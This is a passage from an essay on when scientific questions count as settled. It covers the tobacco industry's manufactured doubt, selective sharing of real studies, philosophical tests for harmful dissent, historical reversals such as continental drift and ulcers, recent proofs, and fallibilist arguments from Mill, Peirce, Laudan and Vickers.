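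Tobacco companies may have learned part of this from sugar producers, who set up a research foundation in 1943. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* notes that its first scientific director, Robert Hockett, moved to the tobacco committee in 1954. Other industries later copied the tobacco companies. In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway traced the same strategies through disputes over acid rain, the ozone hole and climate change. Some of the same people took part. The physicist Frederick Seitz advised the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds on which medical research to fund, and helped found the Marshall Institute, which later disputed climate science. David Michaels, an epidemiologist, described similar campaigns by chemical manufacturers in *Doubt Is Their Product* (2008). In *Navigating Dissent by Managing Value Judgments*, Elliott adds the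 example of drug companies that challenged evidence of side effects.

A legal settlement in 1998 dissolved the tobacco committee's successor and two similar bodies. A US court ruling in 2006 barred the companies from re-creating them, according to *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?*

### Why true studies are enough to mislead

A campaigner can manufacture doubt without faking any results. Suppose a new treatment succeeds 60% of the time and the existing one is known to succeed 50% of the time. Researchers test the new treatment on 1,000 patients, in 100 studies of 10 patients each. By chance, about 37 of these studies will have five or fewer successes, so they will show no advantage over the existing treatment. About 17 of those will have four or fewer, making the new treatment look worse. A campaigner who circulates only the 37 studies can truthfully report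 a success rate of about 44% among some 370 patients.

If the researchers had instead run ten studies of 100 patients each, the campaigner would probably have had nothing to circulate. Only about 3% of studies that size have fifty successes or fewer, so the chance that none of the ten would is roughly three in four.

Even a careful reader can draw the wrong conclusion from selectively shared studies. Suppose an official thinks a new treatment works either 60% or 40% of the time, and gives the 60% rate a 25% chance of being right. Ten scientists each treat ten patients, with 60 successes in total. If the official saw all ten results and applied Bayes' rule, she would be 99.9% confident in the 60% rate. Instead she reads one study with six successes, and a campaigner sends her two more, with four and three. Those three studies contain 13 successes and 17 failures, so her confidence falls to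 about 6%. Her arithmetic is correct and the data are real, but she has wrongly treated the three studies as a fair sample.

Weatherall and colleagues built a computer model of this process. Simulated scientists test a new treatment whose benefit is uncertain, share their results and update their beliefs. Simulated policy makers, who start out sceptical, hear from some scientists and from a "propagandist" who passes on only the results that favour the worse treatment. Under many settings, the scientists correctly agree that the new treatment is better while the policy makers become nearly certain that it is worse. The propagandist is most effective when studies are small, the difference between treatments is slight and policy makers listen to few scientists. Adding scientists often makes things worse if each policy maker still listens to the same number, because the extra studies give the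 propagandist more misleading results to choose from.

In a second version, the propagandist runs studies and hides the unwelcome ones. The propagandist then does best by making each study as small as possible. With 1,000 patients and a 60% success rate, a company could run 1,000 one-patient studies and publish only the 400 or so failures. Weatherall and colleagues conclude that sharing other people's results is often the better strategy, since it costs less and the results don't carry the company's name.

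A journalist can have a similar effect without meaning to. In a third version, the policy makers depend on a reporter who shares one result for each side in every round, which is false balance. They still move towards the truth, but more slowly than if the reporter had picked two results at random. From 1949 to 1987, a federal rule called the Fairness Doctrine required American broadcasters to cover controversial issues in a balanced way, and Oreskes and Conway argue that the tobacco industry used it to get its science on air.

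The model doesn't prove that selective sharing is what delayed action on smoking. Smoking was part of everyday life, including for doctors and legislators, and the companies gave politicians a lot of money. The simulated policy makers are also more naive than many real ones, since they never discount what the propagandist sends. An official who knows that a letter comes from a tobacco company can discount it. The model fits better when she doesn't know who chose the studies, or when a respected scientist sends them.

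The best protection is to find out how many studies exist and what they show taken together. Public registries help by listing clinical trials before the results are known, so readers can notice when some results are never published. Funding a few large studies instead of many small ones would also leave campaigners with fewer results to choose from.

AI is making small, doubtful studies easier to produce. In 2025 Tulsi Suchak and colleagues counted papers that used one large American health survey to link a single factor to a single disease. They found an average of four a year from 2014 to 2021, but 190 in roughly the first nine months of 2024, and suspected that AI tools were partly responsible. A campaigner can use such papers even if nobody wrote them to mislead. Some dissenting papers now come more directly from AI. In March 2025 the journal *Science of Climate Change* published an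 article disputing that human emissions are the main cause of global warming, with the chatbot Grok 3 as its lead author. Readers could see who had written that article, but a campaigner could generate a hundred like it under different names. They would add no more evidence than the first, for the same reason that experts who all share one error count as a single expert.

### Tests for harmful dissent

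Philosophers have tried to say when dissent does more harm than good. Biddle and Leuschner (2015), in *Climate Skepticism and the Manufacture of Doubt*, call dissent "epistemically detrimental" if it gets in the way of producing knowledge. They argue that dissent from a hypothesis does so when all four of these conditions hold:

1. Wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would probably have severe consequences.
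2. The dissenting research breaks established scientific standards.
3. The research goes too far to protect producers from the costs of a mistake, at the public's expense.
4. The risks to producers and to the public fall largely on different people.

Only the second condition concerns the quality of the research. The others are included because bad research does little damage when nobody has a use for it. Physicists would ignore a flawed attack on Einstein's account of simultaneity. Climate scientists can't ignore flawed papers, because politicians and think tanks have used them to demand the scientists' records and call them to hearings.

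Studies of bisphenol A, a chemical in some plastics, show how research can break a standard without falsifying anything. Bisphenol A can act like the hormone oestrogen. By 2005, about 90% of government-funded studies of low doses had found harmful effects, but no industry-funded study had. Some of the industry's researchers had used a strain of rat that barely responds to oestrogen, although toxicologists are supposed to choose animals that respond to the kind of substance they are testing.

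The tobacco campaign meets all four conditions. Smokers and the people around them became ill and died, while the companies kept their profits. The research used to support the doubt was often poor.

Another test is how people argue. In 2007 Mark and Chris Hoofnagle defined denialism as rhetoric that gives the "appearance of legitimate debate where there is none", according to *Manifestation of Health Denialism in Attitudes toward COVID-19 Vaccination*. They listed five techniques, now known by the initials FLICC.

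| Technique | Example from the 1954 tobacco campaign |
|---|---|
| Fake experts | The advertisement cites "distinguished authorities" but names none |
| Logical fallacies | Lung cancer has many possible causes, so smoking may not be one |
| Impossible expectations | Evidence counts for little until there is "proof" |
| Cherry-picking | The pamphlet for doctors stresses favourable studies |
| Conspiracy theories | None in the advertisement |

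FLICC is useful for spotting bad arguments, but it can't show that a question is settled. The Hoofnagles' definition applies only where there is no legitimate debate, so someone has to establish first that there is none. People also use fallacies and selective citation to defend true conclusions. Even a conspiracy theory can be right. Someone who claimed in 1960 that tobacco companies had secretly agreed to mislead the public would have been correct.

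Disclosure of funding is a simpler check and helps readers decide where to look harder, but it may not expose manufactured doubt. The tobacco companies signed the 1954 advertisement and announced that they would pay for the research, while concealing the committee's purpose and who ran it.

How dissenters respond to counterarguments is more revealing. The statistician R. A. Fisher, a paid consultant to the tobacco industry, suggested in the 1950s that some people might have genes that made them more likely both to smoke and to get lung cancer. The objection was reasonable and testable. In 1959 Jerome Cornfield and colleagues pointed out that if smokers had nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers, a hidden cause that explained the whole difference would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers. Nobody had found one. A dissenter could still have looked for such a cause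 after 1959, but repeating the objection without answering Cornfield no longer gave anyone a reason to doubt.

### An honest dissenter

Michael Siegel, a tobacco researcher, had testified for smoking bans in more than 50 cities. In a 2007 article, *Is the tobacco control movement misrepresenting the acute cardiovascular health effects*, he argued that anti-smoking groups were exaggerating how quickly second-hand smoke harms the heart. He reports that other campaigners called him a traitor and accused him of taking tobacco money, and that a discussion list for tobacco policy expelled him.

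Tests based on who benefits would count against Siegel, since tobacco companies could use his doubts and the public would be harmed if he was wrong. But he passes a test based on the quality of his argument, because he examined the published evidence for specific claims and accepted that long exposure to second-hand smoke is harmful. Two years later, a committee of the US Institute of Medicine found it plausible that a brief exposure could trigger a heart attack, but had no direct evidence that one had. The groups may have been right about the danger, but Siegel had reason to say they were overstating the evidence.

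### Do the tests misfire?

Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann argue in *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018) that every available test that excludes harmful dissent also excludes some useful dissent. Furman's review of the book gives two of their examples about financial interests. Paul Offit, a leading defender of vaccine safety, had investments in the vaccine industry, and Rajendra Pachauri, who chaired the IPCC, had a financial interest in alternative energy. A rule against financial interests would have excluded both men.

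They also think Biddle and Leuschner's conditions miss clear cases. People who deny that HIV causes AIDS, or who say vaccines are unsafe, threaten the profits of drug companies, so their dissent doesn't protect producers at the public's expense. The condition about standards has a different weakness, because the two sides may disagree about whether anyone broke a standard. For example, they may disagree about whether a pattern in the data is a signal or noise. Similarly, someone has to judge whether a dissenter has answered her critics or ignored them, and her critics are poorly placed to do it.

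De Melo-Martín and Intemann had earlier argued, in *Who's Afraid of Dissent?*, that targeting dissent to protect policy is "misguided and dangerous". A scientist who expects colleagues to accuse her of manufacturing doubt may keep a good objection to herself. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren were dissenters when they proposed that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. De Melo-Martín and Intemann would rather address distrust of science, because harmful dissent has much less effect when people trust scientists. President Thabo Mbeki of South Africa, for example, suspected AIDS researchers of racism and turned to scientists outside the mainstream. Furman puts the avoidable deaths that followed at 330,000.

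Nash (2018) replies in *In defense of “targeting” some dissent about science* that leaving dissent alone can also be dangerous and that targeting it is sometimes the best option. As Elliott points out, building trust takes years, but an official who receives a dissenting report has to decide what to do with it sooner than that.

Others have tried to repair the tests. *On epistemically detrimental dissent* drops the requirements about motives and severe consequences and keeps two others, skewed research and an effective way of spreading it to the public. This test covers false claims about vaccines regardless of who profits from them. Miller, in *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?*, proposes that dissent is inappropriate if it comes from a politically illegitimate process, distributes the risks of error unjustly, or uses standards of evidence that couldn't produce meaningful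 results. His example of bad standards is an industry researcher who fed ladybirds on corn that had been genetically modified to kill rootworms. Almost all the ladybirds were dead after eight days. In the next experiment, the researcher stopped recording after seven days and concluded that the corn was safe.

The ladybird example is convincing because anyone can see what is wrong with the experiment without knowing who paid for it. Miller's conditions about politics and fairness are less helpful for deciding whether a question is settled, since an unfair process can still produce a correct objection. They are also hard to apply when the risks themselves are in dispute. People who deny that HIV causes AIDS say the drugs cause the illness, so they would call it unfair to give patients the drugs. Miller relies on whichever view is more likely to be based on knowledge, which is sensible but requires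 judging the evidence before judging the dissent.

Elliott thinks the tests work for flagrant cases but are much less reliable for disputed ones. He counts bisphenol A among the disputed cases, because some scholars see the dissent about it as a repeat of the tobacco industry's campaign while others think it deserves to be heard.

Accusing someone of manufacturing doubt means making a claim about motive that usually only internal documents like the 1969 memo can prove. A critic who says that a study was too small, or that it leaves out most of the evidence, doesn't have to prove motive. If the criticism is correct, the study is no reason to reopen the question, even if its author is sincere; otherwise, its challenge to the accepted view deserves an answer, even if a tobacco company paid for the work.

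## How questions open and close over time

In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass and then drifted apart. The coasts of South America and Africa fit together, and the two continents share rock formations and fossils of the same extinct reptiles. Most geologists rejected the idea for half a century, although those in South Africa were more open to it. Opponents explained the fossils by land bridges that had since sunk. Their best objection was that Wegener couldn't name a force strong enough to move a continent. He also put the speed at about 250 centimetres a year, roughly a hundred times too fast.

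New evidence came from the sea floor. Lava records the direction of the Earth's magnetic field as it cools, and that field sometimes reverses. In 1963 Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews suggested that if new sea floor forms at mid-ocean ridges and spreads outwards, the two sides of a ridge should carry matching magnetic stripes. By 1966 survey ships had found clear examples, and by the end of the decade most geologists accepted that continents move. Geologists in the 1920s had good reason to reject Wegener's mechanism, but not to treat the whole question as settled. Sunken land bridges were a poor explanation too, because continental rock is too light to sink into the ocean floor.

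### Three reversals in medicine

In the 1970s nearly all doctors blamed ulcers on stress and excess acid. Drugs that reduced acid healed most ulcers, which seemed to confirm this, but the ulcers usually came back when patients stopped taking the drugs. Doctors also thought bacteria couldn't live in the stomach. A 1954 study of more than 1,000 patients had found none, but it used a stain that shows them poorly.

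Robin Warren noticed curved bacteria in stomach samples in Perth, Australia, in 1979. In a 1982 study of 100 patients, he and Barry Marshall found the bacteria in all 13 people who had ulcers just below the stomach. Marshall drank a culture of the bacteria in 1984 and got an inflamed stomach, though not an ulcer. A trial he and Warren published with colleagues in 1988 gave stronger evidence. Ulcers returned within a year in 84% of patients who still had the bacteria but only 21% of those who had got rid of them. In 1994 a panel convened by the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for infected ulcer patients.

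The American Psychiatric Association listed homosexuality as a mental disorder in the first edition of its diagnostic manual, in 1952, and most psychiatrists agreed. Much of their evidence came from gay men who had sought treatment and were likely to be more troubled than gay men in general. In 1957 the psychologist Evelyn Hooker published the results of personality tests on 30 gay and 30 straight men, none of them in treatment. Experts who read the results couldn't tell which men were gay.

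Activists began disrupting the association's meetings in 1970, and its board removed the diagnosis in December 1973. Members upheld the decision the next year by 5,854 votes to 3,810. Critics have cited that vote ever since as proof that politics decided a medical question. The protests did force the association to act, but Hooker's results were already 16 years old. Whether something is a disorder is also a mixed question, because the word implies that it is bad for the person. Robert Spitzer, who drafted the change, argued that a disorder must regularly cause distress or impair a person's social life, and many gay people had neither problem.

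Opinion on hormone therapy for menopause has changed twice. In the 1990s many doctors prescribed it to prevent heart disease as well as to relieve hot flushes, and in 1992 the American College of Physicians advised all women to consider it. Women who took hormones had between a third and a half less heart disease than those who didn't, but they also tended to be richer and healthier to begin with. The Women's Health Initiative avoided that problem by randomly assigning 16,608 women to combined hormones or a placebo. The researchers stopped the trial early, in 2002. For every 10,000 women who took hormones for a year, there were about eight extra cases of breast cancer and seven of coronary heart disease. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) changed the labels on the whole class of drugs in January 2003, according to CancerNetwork's *FDA removes black box warning for breast cancer and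 other indications*.

Many doctors and patients then applied the result to all women, although the trial's participants were 63 on average and most women who want treatment are much younger. In 2007 the trial's researchers reported that women who started hormones within ten years of menopause had 24% less heart disease than those on placebo. The margin of error ran from 50% less to 16% more, so the finding didn't show that starting early protects the heart.

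The FDA began removing its most prominent warnings from menopausal hormone therapies in November 2025, after experts called for the change at a panel discussion in July, according to Healio's *FDA approves revised hormone therapy black box warning for menopause treatments* (2026). The agency relied partly on a reanalysis of data from women who had started treatment early, epocrates reported in *Six menopausal hormone therapies receive first round of FDA‑approved label updates* (2026). Warnings about heart disease and breast cancer remain further down the label. RAPS's *FDA to remove boxed warnings from hormone therapies* reports that the agency also wanted labels to suggest starting before age 60 or within ten years of menopause.

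Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said that removing the boxed warnings would give women information free from "exaggeration or fear". The Medical Letter, which reviews drugs for doctors, was more cautious and called for long-term safety data on younger women. The FDA relabelled three more products in October 2026 without an advisory committee and without presenting evidence, Reiss (2026) reported for the Israeli news site ynet. A label change is therefore weaker evidence than a new trial. In *There's new guidance on menopause symptoms like hot flashes*, Ungar (2026) reports a growing consensus that doctors should treat the symptoms. Whether hormones also protect younger women's hearts remains contested, and the 2002 result still holds for women like those in the trial.

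### Counting medical reversals

Diana Herrera-Perez and colleagues looked for other established practices that had failed when researchers tested them properly. In a 2019 paper, they reviewed just over 3,000 randomised trials published in three leading journals, *JAMA*, *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, mostly between 2003 and 2017. In 396 of the trials, about 13%, an established practice was no better than an older or simpler alternative.

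Many of the trials tested new treatments, which can't be reversed because doctors haven't adopted them yet, so the 13% figure doesn't measure how much of medicine is wrong. An earlier count by Vinay Prasad and colleagues, covering the *New England Journal* from 2001 to 2010, separated out 363 trials of established practices. About 40% of those reversed the practice and 38% confirmed it.

Even the 40% figure overstates medicine's error rate, because researchers choose to test the practices they doubt. They don't run trials to see whether people with type 1 diabetes need insulin, for example. Suppose doctors use 1,000 treatments, of which 50 don't work. They doubt 100 of the treatments, including 40 of the 50 that don't work. If researchers test only those 100, they will reverse 40% of what they test, though only 5% of all treatments are useless. Editors at leading journals also prefer surprising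 results, which further raises the share of reversals among the trials they publish.

### Two questions that closed

The question of whether smoking causes lung cancer closed between the early 1950s and the US Surgeon General's report in 1964. In 1951 Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill wrote to every doctor in Britain asking about their smoking. About 40,000 gave usable replies, and Doll and Hill then tracked deaths among them. By 1956 the death rate from lung cancer was more than 20 times higher among heavy smokers than among non-smokers, with light and moderate smokers in between. Earlier sceptics had asked for this kind of study. An American study of nearly 190,000 men found much the same.

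The Riemann hypothesis closed much more suddenly, after 167 years. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that the important zeros of a certain function, the points where its value is zero, all lie on one line. If so, the number of primes up to any large number stays very close to the value given by a known formula. Most mathematicians believed him, and computers had checked the first ten trillion zeros without finding an exception. But a pattern can hold in every case tried and still fail later. The related Mertens conjecture had held in every case tried before Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved it in 1985.

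On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic who had worked with the company's AI model Claude, released a 17-million-line proof written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. That day Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, warned that "a claimed proof is not yet an accepted proof", which was the right way to describe it for about 24 hours.

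The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors, and two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly the Mathlib statement. Several independent programs then checked the logic, including two that come with formal proofs that they can't accept an invalid proof. Mathematicians know that the hypothesis is true, but they don't yet fully understand why, because they still have to work out the ideas behind the proof.

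### Building on an unproved assumption

A month earlier, computer scientists had lost an assumption that many had relied on for years. It concerned 3-SAT, a puzzle with n variables that can each be true or false. The solver gets a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true" and has to decide whether some choice of values satisfies all of them. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), under which, for some fixed number c above zero, every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps. A stronger version, SETH, covers puzzles with longer conditions and implies that when the conditions are long enough, no method can do much better than trying every combination.

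In October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm that refutes both. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains it in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity. Its running time is governed by 2 raised to a constant multiple of

n × log log n / √(log n).

The fraction log log n / √(log n) shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below cn, however small c is. OpenAI supplied a Lean proof, and other researchers posted simpler arguments within days. An elementary argument followed a month later, which the mathematician John D. Cook (2026) discusses in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

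Researchers had used ETH and SETH to show that other problems are hard. In 2015 Artūrs Bačkurs and Piotr Indyk of MIT proved that if SETH is true, no method for computing edit distance can be much faster than the existing one. Edit distance is the number of changes needed to turn one string of letters into another, and biologists use it to compare DNA. The *Boston Globe* reported that computer scientists had spent 40 years looking for "a Solution That Doesn't Exist". Quanta Magazine (2015) noted that the result depended on SETH, which nobody had proved. Vice's *A new MIT proof confirms the computational difficulty of a classic algorithmic* also mentioned SETH, but called it "most assuredly not violate-able".

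Bačkurs and Indyk's proof is still correct, because it only showed what follows if SETH is true, but we can no longer use it to judge whether a faster method exists. Fortnow stresses that the consequences of ETH and SETH could still be true even though the hypotheses are false. The new algorithm also doesn't help with some hard problems, such as the travelling salesman problem.

An established result has passed a test that would probably have exposed it if it were false, such as a proof in mathematics or a good trial in medicine. A working assumption lets researchers proceed before anyone has managed such a test. One example is the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH), for which the main evidence was that decades of searching had produced no faster algorithm. Suppose someone starts out 50% confident that no faster algorithm exists, and thinks that if one did, researchers would have an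 even chance of missing it. The failed search should raise her confidence to only 67%. *An Invitation to "Fine-grained Complexity of NP-Complete Problems" (2026)*, a survey from January, also noted that researchers had already beaten brute force on several classic problems where people once thought it impossible.

Working assumptions are still useful. In *Truth vs. Proof in Computational Complexity*, Barak (2012) argues that refusing to take any view without a proof would be too sceptical. But acting on an assumption can stop people from testing it. In an MIT statement reprinted by R&D World, the computer scientist Barna Saha called SETH "very widely believed" and said that people would stop trying to find a much faster method for edit distance.

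In 2016 Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* that researchers couldn't be completely confident in SETH or the unique games conjecture, but probably wouldn't disprove either soon. OpenAI released a proof of the unique games conjecture in October 2026, as Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) reports. SETH was disproved weeks later. Until that autumn, it was accurate to say that most experts believed both assumptions and the Riemann hypothesis, and that nobody had proved them.

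### How moral and political questions close

In the 1990s, Joseph Overton of the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan, developed the idea of the Overton window to explain what think tanks do. He ordered the possible policies on an issue from most to least government control. The window is the part of that range the public will accept at a given time, and a politician who supports a policy outside it risks losing the next election. Overton thought that politicians mostly follow the window and that think tanks and social movements can shift it by changing what the public believes.

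The Overton window shows which positions a politician can safely support, not which ones are right. In 1800, the immediate abolition of slavery was outside it in the American South.

In *The "Uncensored War"* (1986), a study of American reporting on Vietnam, Daniel Hallin sorted the subjects journalists cover into three spheres. In the sphere of consensus, journalists assume everyone agrees and feel free to take a side. In the sphere of legitimate controversy, they report both sides. They ignore or ridicule views in the sphere of deviance. Hallin found that reporters treated the war more critically as political leaders in Washington began to disagree about it. Journalists who follow politicians this way will treat a question as closed whenever the main parties agree, even if the parties are wrong.

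When Gallup first asked about same-sex marriage in 1996, 27% of Americans thought the law should recognise it. Support passed 50% in 2011 and had reached 60% by May 2015, a month before the Supreme Court legalised it nationwide. Support peaked at 71% in 2022 and 2023 and was 68% in 2025. Among Republicans, however, it fell from 55% in 2022 to 41% in 2025, when 88% of Democrats were in favour. The legal question has been closed since 2015, but the political one is less firmly closed than it looked a few years ago.

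### Which agreements were fragile

The agreements that later collapsed had weaknesses that people could have noticed at the time. Doctors began recommending hormones to prevent heart disease in healthy women before anyone had run a large trial. Psychiatrists had mostly studied patients. The acid theory couldn't explain why ulcers kept returning, and geologists' views on drift depended partly on which country they worked in. By contrast, researchers had tested the link between smoking and cancer in several ways that could have disproved it.

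Dozens of studies had linked hormone therapy to less heart disease, but most of them compared women who had chosen hormones with women who hadn't, so the same flaw could have biased all their results. The evidence on smoking was of several different kinds, so no single flaw would explain all of it.

These signs are easier to see in hindsight, and many beliefs with the same weaknesses turn out to be true. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, went unproved for more than 350 years before a proof confirmed it. A missing test is a reason to call an answer unproved, but not to expect the opposite answer. An overturned belief in one field is also little evidence against a well-tested one in another.

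### When a change of opinion is evidence

A change of opinion is evidence for the new view only if it would have been less likely were that view false. In the 1960s, magnetic stripes in the sea floor convinced geologists that it was spreading. The stripes probably wouldn't have been there otherwise, so even a person who knew nothing about magnetism could treat the geologists' change of mind as good evidence. If people change their minds because their party did, and the party would have done so whatever the answer was, the change is not evidence.

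The shift on same-sex marriage seems to have had both kinds of cause. Dawn Baunach found that most of the rise in support between 1988 and 2010 came from people changing their minds, and less from younger generations replacing older ones. Many had learned that a friend or relative was gay. Opponents had also predicted that same-sex marriage would weaken marriage for everyone else, and people could check this prediction after Massachusetts allowed same-sex marriage in 2004. A 2024 review of 96 studies by RAND, a research organisation, found no such harm. To the extent that people changed their minds in response to this, the change is some evidence that the objections were weak. Others probably just followed the people around them.

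The recent fall in support for same-sex marriage among Republicans is weaker evidence for the other side, because no new finding of harm preceded it. Party loyalty is the likelier cause, since the fall came during a wider political fight over gender and sexuality. Someone who objects to same-sex marriage on religious grounds can correctly reply that neither the rise nor the fall bears on her reasons, because she never based them on the effects of same-sex marriage. Anyone who wants to answer her has to discuss those reasons.

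## The case against declaring any question closed

Experts have sometimes agreed on an answer for decades and then abandoned it, as geologists did when they accepted continental drift. Some people conclude that nobody should ever declare a question closed. Fallibilism, the view that any belief could turn out to be wrong, seems to support them, but the philosophers who developed it mostly wanted something narrower than a ban on conclusions.

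### Mill's argument

The best-known version of this argument is in chapter 2 of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill opposed silencing any opinion, by law or social pressure. He thought social pressure was more effective than law in England, because people who could lose their living over an opinion kept it to themselves.

One of Mill's reasons for opposing the suppression of an opinion is that the opinion may be true. People who suppress it are sure it is false, but by stopping others from hearing the case for it, they treat themselves as infallible. Mill gives the example of the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius, whom he considered the most enlightened man of his time. Marcus Aurelius persecuted Christians because he sincerely believed their religion would break society apart. Mill also rejects the comforting idea that truth always survives persecution. By his count, authorities put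 down at least twenty attempts at a Reformation before Luther's.

Some people would protect a belief because it is useful, whether or not it is true. Mill answers that people can also disagree about whether a belief is useful, and that they can't judge this fairly if one side isn't allowed to say it is false.

Mill thinks the unpopular opinion is more often partly true and supplies something the accepted view leaves out. When educated Europeans in the eighteenth century admired modern civilisation, Rousseau attacked it. Mill thinks Rousseau was further from the truth than they were, but right about things they had missed, such as the hypocrisy of polite society. This reason for keeping questions open works best for questions of value, such as how to weigh property against equality. It is weaker for specific facts, since Holocaust denial doesn't supply a missing part of the history.

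Even a true belief can become what Mill calls "dead dogma" if nobody challenges it. People forget the reasons for it, and eventually what it means. He describes Christians who sincerely agree that the poor are blessed but never let this affect how they live. Mill also argues that people who can't answer the other side's reasons have no grounds for preferring their own view. He thinks they should be able to hear those reasons from someone who believes them or, if nobody does, imagine the strongest case a believer could make.

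Mill exempts mathematics from his argument because he thinks there is nothing to say on the wrong side of a mathematical question, but mathematicians can still be wrong about whether they have a proof. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map was accepted for 11 years before Percy Heawood found the flaw.

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill says that our safest beliefs rest only on "a standing invitation to the whole world to prove them unfounded". His example is Newton's physics, which people could trust because anyone was free to question it. Also in 1859, the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit was shifting slightly faster than Newton's theory predicted. Einstein explained the difference in 1915 with a theory that replaced Newton's.

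Mill expected the number of undisputed doctrines to grow as people learned more, and thought this number was almost a measure of human well-being. He considered the loss of opponents a drawback, but a smaller one than the benefit of agreeing on the truth. He asked teachers to make up for the loss, for instance by questioning students as Socrates did. A biology teacher can do this by having a class answer the best objections to evolution, without giving creationism equal time.

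### Keeping inquiry open

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who coined the word "fallibilism", wrote "Do not block the way of inquiry", a rule published after his death in *The Collected Papers* (1931). He listed four ways of breaking it: claiming absolute certainty, saying that something can never be known, saying that something has no explanation, and saying that a law has reached its final form. Calling a question permanently unanswerable can block inquiry as much as calling it settled. For example, the philosopher Auguste Comte wrote in 1835 that nobody could ever learn what the stars are made of, but by the 1860s astronomers were identifying chemical elements from starlight.

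Peirce didn't want people to pretend to doubt what they believe. In manuscripts from 1873, he wrote that "living doubt is the life of investigation" and that inquiry stops when doubt does. He also saw that people can act without being certain. If he thought an insurance company might fail, he would still buy a policy but pay less for it.

In *Against Method* (1975), Paul Feyerabend argued that scientists should develop theories that contradict accepted ones, and revive rejected ones, as Copernicus did with the ancient idea that the Earth moves. His reason was that some evidence against a theory is visible only to people using a rival theory. For example, the second law of thermodynamics, as understood in the nineteenth century, implied that heat can't keep something moving when everything around it is at the same temperature. Tiny particles suspended in water do keep moving, but nobody could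 measure the heat involved precisely enough to show the conflict. In 1905 Einstein used a rival theory, in which heat is the motion of molecules, to predict how far the particles should drift. Jean Perrin's experiments confirmed the prediction, and physicists now treat the second law as a statistical rule.

A discovery in China also supports Feyerabend. In 1971 Tu Youyou was looking for a malaria drug when she reread a fourth-century remedy that called for soaking sweet wormwood in cold water. Her team had been using heat, which destroyed the active ingredient. Extracting it at a lower temperature gave them artemisinin, now a standard treatment. But they had collected about 2,000 traditional recipes, and very few proved useful. Feyerabend's argument is a good reason to let some researchers test old ideas, but not to believe them or teach them as serious possibilities.

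### Laudan's list of failed theories

*A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (Laudan, 1981) lists twelve theories that once explained and predicted a great deal but relied on things that don't exist. One is the theory that light is a wave in an invisible substance called the aether. It predicted that a bright spot would appear in the centre of a round disc's shadow, and scientists later observed one. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell thought the aether was better confirmed than any other theoretical entity in physics.

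Laudan argued against inferring from a theory's success that it is probably close to the truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* describes a broader argument, the "pessimistic induction", that today's successful theories will fail too. But we can't calculate a failure rate from a list of failed theories without also counting the ones that lasted.

Defenders of science reply that much of an old theory often survives. The Encyclopedia of Philosophy and the Social Sciences (2012) cites John Worrall, who argues that physicists have kept the mathematical structure of their theories for centuries. But that continuity doesn't help much in deciding what to believe now. In *Realism*, the philosopher John Norton points out that calling a theory approximately true doesn't identify where it is wrong. *Second Level Evidence for Future-Proof Science* argues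 that a successful prediction can show that part of a theory is true without showing exactly which part.

Laudan's examples are all broad explanations, and narrower findings have lasted better. Chemists gave up phlogiston, a substance that burning was supposed to release, but they still accept that metals gain weight when burned. The claim that smoking causes cancer is more like the finding about metals than the theory of phlogiston. Laudan's list is therefore a better reason to be cautious about deep theories than about well-tested facts.

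### Has a strong consensus ever been wrong?

Vickers gives the strongest reply to the pessimists in *What is future-proof science?* (2022). He claims that no consensus that passed his 95% test, including its diversity condition, has ever been overturned. In a passage quoted by KLG, a biochemist who writes for the blog Naked Capitalism, Vickers calls the international scientific community "infallible" at judging when it has enough evidence, though Mill thought nobody could rightly be called infallible.

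The best evidence for Vickers's claim comes from cases where scientists agreed on something before anyone could see it. In *Should we really believe scientific facts will last forever*, Vickers cites drifting continents, which satellites can now track, and the structures of benzene and DNA. Better instruments could have shown that the consensus was wrong, but each time they confirmed it.

Nineteenth-century physics looks like a counterexample, because physicists were confident about laws that relativity and quantum mechanics later replaced. Vickers, in *Don't we all believe in scientific facts?*, answers that these physicists were nearly all wealthy white men from a few Western countries, so they don't meet his diversity condition. He adds that he can "choose to raise the bar high". But if he can raise the bar whenever a consensus fails, no failure could count against his view. Laudan made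 the same complaint about philosophers who dismissed awkward cases by saying the science wasn't yet "mature".

Inmaculada de Melo-Martín, one of three reviewers Vickers was replying to, thinks the reasoning is circular. We predict which claims will last by checking that the community was diverse enough, but we learn how much diversity is enough from claims that lasted. Vickers replies that some claims can be checked independently, as continental drift can be by satellite. That breaks the circle, but he would also have to set the required level of diversity before looking at the failures.

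Another reviewer, David Harker, asks what would have happened if a more diverse group of geologists had also rejected continental drift. Vickers answers that this never happened. He also suggests that a physics community with more women would have been more cautious, and cites two studies of overconfidence in men. One of them studied people who trade shares, so it is weak evidence about physicists.

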